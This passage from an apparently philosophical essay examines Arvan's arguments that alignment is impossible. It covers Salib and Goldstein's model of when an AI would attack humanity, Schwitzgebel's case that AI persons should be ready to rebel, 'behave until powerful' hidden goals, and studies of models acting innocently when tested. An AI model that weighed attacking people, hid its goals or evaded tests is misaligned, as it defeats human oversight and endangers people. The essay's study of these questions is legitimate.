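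Hume himself gives the example that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians tempted the Europeans to treat them without justice, or even humanity. This supports Arvan's psychological point, but it is also a good reason to reject Hume's theory, because the colonists' victims suffered an injustice whether or not they could resist it.

### Can trade do the work of equality?

People often treat weaker people decently. Most adults could easily overpower their frail parents but look after them instead. Arvan could reply that affection is unreliable, and that laws made and enforced by people with roughly equal powers also protect the frail. Still, a Human-Like AMA would presumably inherit the human capacity for affection along with the failings he emphasises.

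Salib and Goldstein propose a basis for peace between humans and AI that doesn't depend on affection. Current law treats AI systems as property. A company will want to shut down or reprogram a capable AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI will have reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A promise not to switch it off isn't credible, because humans could break the promise once it became inconvenient.

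Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might sell a cure for cancer in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals. Both sides gain from each trade, and over many years the gains become so large that destroying the other side would be a waste. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce small contracts, and keeping them builds trust. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trust would still matter, because mutual attack remains a stable outcome in their model even with these rights. If either side expects an attack, it has reason to attack first.

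They argue that peace depends on whether a side expects to gain more from attacking than from cooperating, not on whether it would win. Suppose, for illustration, that victory over humanity is worth 100 to an AI, defeat is worth 0 and continued peace is worth 95. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning, attacking is worth 90, so it keeps the peace even though it is much stronger. If its chance rises to 99%, attacking is worth 99, so it attacks. Peace therefore doesn't require equal power, but it still depends on the balance of power and on what humans have to offer. If humans had so little left to sell that peace was worth only 80, the AI would attack even with a 90% chance of winning.

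Salib and Goldstein concede that these rights will do little good if humans have nothing left to sell that is worth buying, but they expect this to take longer than many people think. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Similarly, an AI better than humans at everything may gain by leaving them the less valuable work. The comparison is weaker if the AI can copy itself, since one copy can operate while another types, at least until computing power runs short.

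Even a stable peace may not be just. Rawls discusses an example in which Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist, must divide the evenings on which they can play. One theory of fair bargaining gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17, because Matthew prefers both of them playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Rawls objects that this rewards Matthew for being better placed to make threats. A much stronger AMA could get favourable terms from humans in the same way, and so could humans who controlled its power supply.

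Salib and Goldstein also think that giving AIs rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement would probably make humans less safe, and they take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. They suggest that denying AIs privacy may not wrong them if they don't value it for its own sake. But a Human-Like AMA might well value it, since humans do. Salib and Goldstein say they are asking what would keep humans safe, not what would be right overall. Arvan thinks it is impossible to prevent slavery and extermination without equal powers. Their proposal could do this, but it might leave AMAs as second-class persons.

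### Arvan's four remedies

Arvan considers four ways to bring about circumstances of justice and finds a problem with each. The first is moral enhancement, perhaps through implants that make humans and AMAs treat each other fairly. He objects that this might overcorrect, as with Better-Human AMAs. He also objects that most people would refuse the implants and that AMAs would have the same right to refuse. This second objection is persuasive for persons who already exist. But the designers of a new AMA have to give it some character, and it is hard to see how they would wrong it by making it fair-minded.

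The same distinction matters for the second remedy, which is to limit AMAs' intelligence or confine them to controlled environments. Arvan questions whether justice allows society to decide what capacities another person may have. Confining an existing AMA does look like imprisoning someone who has committed no crime, but building a less intelligent AMA in the first place takes nothing away from anyone. This may be the most promising of the four remedies, though every developer would have to respect the limit and the AMAs would have to stay below it. Keeping them below it would mean preventing existing persons from improving themselves, which raises Arvan's question again.

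Enhancing humans until they match AMAs would avoid restricting anyone, but Arvan expects it to start an arms race like those between rival countries. It might also divide humanity, because enhanced people could dominate everyone else long before they caught up with AMAs.

The remaining remedy is mass surveillance of AMAs. Arvan asks whether it is just to watch persons in this way, but doesn't answer. We accept closer monitoring of people who could do a lot of damage. Airliners, for example, record what their pilots say in the cockpit. Salib and Goldstein add that opponents who can't judge each other's strength are more likely to fight, and they point to nuclear agreements that rely on repeated exchanges of information. Inspecting what AMAs can do would be easier to defend than reading their private thoughts, especially if AMAs could inspect human weapons in return.

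Arvan assesses each remedy separately, but inspections, the right to trade and limits on new AMAs might work better together, because each would leave less for the others to do.

### Willing servants

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by making AMAs that want to serve us. Steve Petersen, whose blended-goal agents Arvan also discusses, has defended a similar idea. As *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* recounts, he imagines a "Person-o-matic" that makes persons to order, and argues that it is permissible to use it to create persons who want above all to serve us. These persons would not need a kill switch or want to dominate anyone.

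Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's 2020 example of Sun Probe makes this look much less innocent. Sun Probe is a conscious, intelligent scientific instrument whose makers have given it a deep desire to dive into the sun and collect data. It believes it freely chose this mission. Schwitzgebel and Garza think an AI with human-like moral status should have self-respect and enough time to explore its values and perhaps change them.

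Schwitzgebel goes further in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons* (2025). He argues that a self-respecting person can't be relied on always to put other people's interests first, and should be ready to rebel, even violently, against serious enough oppression. Creating a class of cheerful servants would be morally like creating a race of happy slaves. If he is right, an AI person we treat justly can't also be perfectly safe. We accept this risk from other humans partly because no single human can overpower the rest of us. An AI person might be able to, so Arvan's worry about unequal powers still applies.

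Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) consider a broader range of AI systems in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, including systems that aren't persons but may have interests. They point out that safety measures such as confinement, deception, surveillance and altering a system's values would raise serious ethical questions if we used them on humans or animals. They conclude that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong, and recommend looking for measures that serve both aims while preparing for the conflicts that remain. The contracts proposed by Salib and Goldstein might be one such measure, since Salib and Goldstein argue that private-law rights would also protect AI wellbeing better than a bare right not to be switched off.

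There is also some experimental evidence of a conflict. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) fine-tuned models with versions of Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on written principles. It found a substantial trade-off between giving models values that would help them flourish, if they had any wellbeing, and giving them values that reduce the risk they pose to humanity. Making models inherently subordinate to human authorities also made them easier to misuse, which is a problem for Petersen's servants even if creating them wrongs nobody. These results depend on how the paper defines and measures flourishing and risk, and they aren't evidence that any current model has wellbeing.

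## How did the paper lead to the claim that alignment is a fool's errand?

Arvan was much more hopeful in 2018. His paper introducing the moral-semantic trilemma also proposed a way out of it and even suggested that AI could become better than people at interpreting morality. By 2025, he was arguing that nobody can ever reliably align a large language model. The 2022 paper falls between these positions.

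### The hopeful proposal of 2018

Arvan proposed giving AI a capacity for "mental time-travel", which means imagining different possible pasts and futures and what it would be like to live through them. He thinks human conscience depends on this capacity. Psychopaths seem to have little of it, and in adolescents the brain regions responsible for it are still developing. In experiments he cites, people prompted to think about their futures saved more money and were less willing to lie or cheat. Inhibiting mental time-travel with magnetic stimulation made both prudent and moral decisions worse.

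These findings link foresight to good behaviour in humans, who fear punishment and feel guilt. A machine with the same foresight but no such feelings might use it to work out how to manipulate people. Arvan therefore wanted to give AI human-like motives as well, which he illustrates with someone tempted to steal from a shop. An impulsive person sees that the manager is looking away and takes the item. A person with a conscience also worries about unlikely outcomes, such as the manager turning round or the guilt they might feel later. They want to know what their future self will wish they had done, but can't yet know.

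Arvan's answer is that they should act in a way that every future self they might become could endorse. Some of those selves will care about other people, so he argues that this leads to four principles of fairness: minimise coercion, help one another, negotiate fair compromises when ideals conflict, and develop the habit of doing all this. An AI that reasoned this way would settle the meaning of a word such as "harm" by a process of negotiation:

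1. It estimates which agents around it are generally motivated by the principles.
2. It treats those agents as the moral community, which excludes outright racists, for example.
3. It works out which interpretations of the word this community accepts, correcting for unfair differences in bargaining power.
4. It chooses the best interpretation for the situation from within or near that range.
5. It responds to the community's feedback.
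6. Its decision becomes one more example from which the community's standards evolve.

Arvan imagines two families, old friends, driving side by side on a motorway. A distracted driver is about to hit the first family's car from behind and start a pile-up that could kill six people. The car's AI could prevent this by steering into the friends' car, which would kill three children. Arvan thinks a program with a strict rule about minimising harm would steer into the friends' car. An AI that followed his six steps would notice that people disagree deeply about such cases, and would probably leave the driver of its car in control. If public opinion moved towards saving the greater number, the AI's behaviour would change accordingly. It would also reject a plan to enslave humanity for humanity's own good, because it would foresee that everyone would be horrified.

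Chess programs already simulate outcomes more reliably than people do, so Arvan expects AI to negotiate more reliably too. But the four principles contain words such as "coercion", which the AI has to interpret. He replies that a machine with human-like foresight and motives would interpret them as humans do. This assumes that its designers succeeded in giving it those motives. In a footnote, he warns that an AI that learned mental time-travel by itself might learn a disastrously different version, and he calls hard-coding it far safer. Developers have since built large language models, which instead learn almost everything from data.

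### From unsolved to impossible

In 2022, Arvan still saw reasons for "cautious optimism" in modelling AI on human moral learning, although he now worried about what a human-like machine would do with superhuman abilities. He also did not claim that Inhuman AMAs are uncontrollable. He said we might be able to control and align an AI if we could know with certainty that training had given it the intended goals.

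Arvan later argued that we can never know this. He makes the argument in a peer-reviewed paper in *AI & Society* and more briefly in an opinion article for Scientific American. The article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), calls alignment a fool's errand and describes his argument as a proof. A language model is too complex for researchers to see directly what it has learned. They have to infer it from the model's answers and from activity inside its network, and they can only make a finite number of observations.

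Suppose that everything researchers have seen an AI do fits the rule "tell humans the truth". Arvan points out that it fits another rule equally well: "tell humans the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie". That date has passed and no AI took power, which rules out this version. But the same rule with any future date, such as one in 2027 or 2040, still fits everything researchers have seen.

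The argument draws on two well-known philosophical puzzles. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support two incompatible predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

Saul Kripke found a similar puzzle in Wittgenstein. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) explains it with a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, they answer 125. But all their earlier sums also fit a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. A sceptic can therefore say that nothing in their past use of "plus" makes 125 the right answer. The 2026 paper uses the puzzle to argue that a model can't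 acquire a word's meaning from finite past uses alone, while Arvan uses it to argue that researchers can't find out which function a model has learned.

Much of this continues the 2022 paper, which already argued that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to the real world, that an AI might hide its real goals, and that looking inside the network might not reveal them. The later article also reuses the *I, Robot* example, and Arvan repeats the comparison with children who leave home as a guest on the Ethical Machines podcast episode *AI is Uncontrollable* (2025).

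But the 2022 paper doesn't contain the later proof. Its argument about deception requires a machine that has a goal the test frustrates and is intelligent enough to fool its testers. The later proof relies on Goodman's and Kripke's puzzles, which require neither, because the rival rules fit the evidence whether or not the machine is deceiving anyone. It also doesn't depend on the three types of AMA, since it applies to any language model, however human its understanding of morality. And the 2022 paper draws no conclusion like the one in the *AI & Society* paper, that misalignment is vastly more probable than alignment no matter how much evidence researchers collect.

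Arvan supports this conclusion by saying that a model can receive uncountably many prompts. The number is actually finite, because prompts are finite strings of text and a model can take in only so much text at once. This mistake hardly affects the argument, since there are still far too many possible prompts for anyone to test. His inference from the number of rival rules to their probability is much more doubtful.

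### Does "infinitely many" mean "more probable"?

The probabilities of competing rules can't add up to more than 1, so infinitely many rules can't all have the same nonzero probability, and most of them must be very improbable.

Suppose we start by giving the plain rule, "tell the truth", a probability of 0.9. We divide the other 0.1 among infinitely many rules that tell the truth until some cut-off date, with 0.05 for the first date, 0.025 for the second, and so on, halving each time. If three dates pass and the model is still truthful, this rules out three rivals and leaves 0.0125 for the rest. The probability of the plain rule is now 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.0125), or about 0.986. Infinitely many rivals remain, but the evidence has made the plain rule more probable.

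A much more suspicious observer could start by giving the plain rule a probability of only 0.01 and dividing the other 0.99 among the dates in the same way. After ten dates, the plain rule's probability would be about 0.91.

Belrose and Pope (2024) make a related objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had argued that AIs might become schemers partly because so many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme. Belrose and Pope reply that the number of such goals is not evidence unless we assume that each goal is equally likely, and they reject that assumption. They compare Carlsmith's argument with a counting argument that neural networks should overfit, which means doing well on training data and badly on new data. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more are wrong on new data than right. If training picked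 among these functions at random, neural networks would be useless, but they often do well on new data.

Another reason to give the date rules little weight is that a language model works from the text it is given and has no built-in calendar. To start lying on a certain date, it would need some way to recognise the date and change its behaviour. This mechanism wouldn't improve its answers before that date, so nothing in ordinary training would favour it.

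Arvan can reply that the starting probability of 0.9 needs a defence. We might defend it by pointing to how training has worked in the past, but those observations are finite too, and someone can always invent a rule under which training works differently from tomorrow. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims certainty. But engineers and doctors also judge bridges and medicines from finite evidence, so if the reply showed that a safe model was improbable, it would show the same about a safe bridge.

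Arvan's better reply is that some of the rivals aren't contrived. "Behave until powerful" contains no arbitrary date, and plenty of human tyrants have followed it. In his Scientific American article, he says that the best strategy for achieving a misaligned goal is to hide it. A model that could plan might work this out without any special machinery. In his example about 1 January 2026, the condition about gaining power is therefore more convincing than the date.

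Waiting does nothing to rule out the rival rule, "behave until powerful." If we give it and the plain rule a probability of 0.5 each, they will still be equal after a thousand dates, provided the model has never had power or believed it had. Testers can make progress only if the model might mistake a test for a real opportunity. Suppose a model that follows the rival rule would mistake one simulated opportunity in five for a real one and misbehave. If a model passes ten independent tests of this kind, the probability of the plain rule rises from 0.5 to about 0.90. If the rival rule would lead to misbehavior in only one test in a hundred, ten passes raise the probability to just 0.53.

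Belrose and Pope go too far when they conclude that without the indifference assumption there is very little reason left to worry about scheming. The strategic advantage of hiding a bad goal doesn't depend on counting goals. How much we should worry depends on whether training produces such goals, how well models recognise tests, and whether researchers have other ways of finding what a model hides.

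### What researchers have found

Some of the evidence supports Arvan. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI, cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues. They found that AIs can tell when someone is testing them and may act innocently to pass tests they would otherwise fail. As models get better at this, passing a test becomes weaker evidence of good behavior. But the researchers did catch the models doing it, so this kind of deception can sometimes be detected.

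A 2025 experiment at Anthropic gives more reason for hope. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. So researchers may be able to learn things from a model's internal workings and training data that they can't learn from its answers. But the teams knew they were looking for something, and a goal that a more capable model acquired by accident might be much harder to find.

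Arvan would also say that the teams learned only what the model's objective was up to then. The online essay *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* suggests an answer, although it doesn't discuss Arvan. It grants that a neural network could in principle hide deception too well for anyone to detect, but it distinguishes what a network could do from what training tends to produce. Similarly, no method can prove how every possible program will behave, yet engineers prove important facts about many of the programs people use.

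The essay also suggests that deception is a fairly high-level process, and that only a few such processes may be active as a model produces each piece of text. If so, checking them all might take little work. The essay offers this only as a plausible story, and says dangerous AI will very likely arrive before the tools are ready. A plausible story is enough to cast doubt on a claim that interpretability can never work, though it gives us no reason to trust current models.

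Tests could also fail without any deception. If a model wrongly believed that it was in a simulation, it might do real harm while thinking that nothing was at stake. A search for secret goals wouldn't reveal this recklessness, because the model wouldn't have any.

### Governing AI as people are governed

In his 2025 article, Arvan says that we can still get adequately aligned behaviour from language models, but only the way we get it from human beings, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour, deter bad behaviour and correct those who misbehave.

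The 2025 article's reliance on police and armies to restrain AI is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, and the article doesn't mention the conflict. In 2022, Arvan argued that it might be impossible to give humans and much more capable machines incentives to treat each other even minimally justly. If he was right, police and armies will have the most trouble restraining highly capable AI, which we have the most reason to fear. The conflict is smaller for today's models, which people can still shut down, but the 2025 article also covers AI that gains power over humanity.

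The description of the Ethical Machines episode says we should never give an AI more control than we would give an individual person. This might reduce the tension, because it would help preserve the rough equality that Arvan thinks justice needs. But an AI's abilities may let it take more authority than people give it. A company could also run a million copies of one model, each with the authority of a single employee, and together they would have far more power than any person.

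Deterrence also faces the problem that Arvan raises for safety testing. If a model has always responded to threats and rewards, its behavior fits the rules "respond to incentives" and "respond to incentives until powerful" equally well. If we can never determine from finite evidence which rule a model has learned, we can't know that deterring it will keep working. Arvan could answer that deterrence, unlike alignment, doesn't have to be reliable, since the police don't prevent every crime. But a society that survives crimes by individual people might not survive one by a superintelligent AI.
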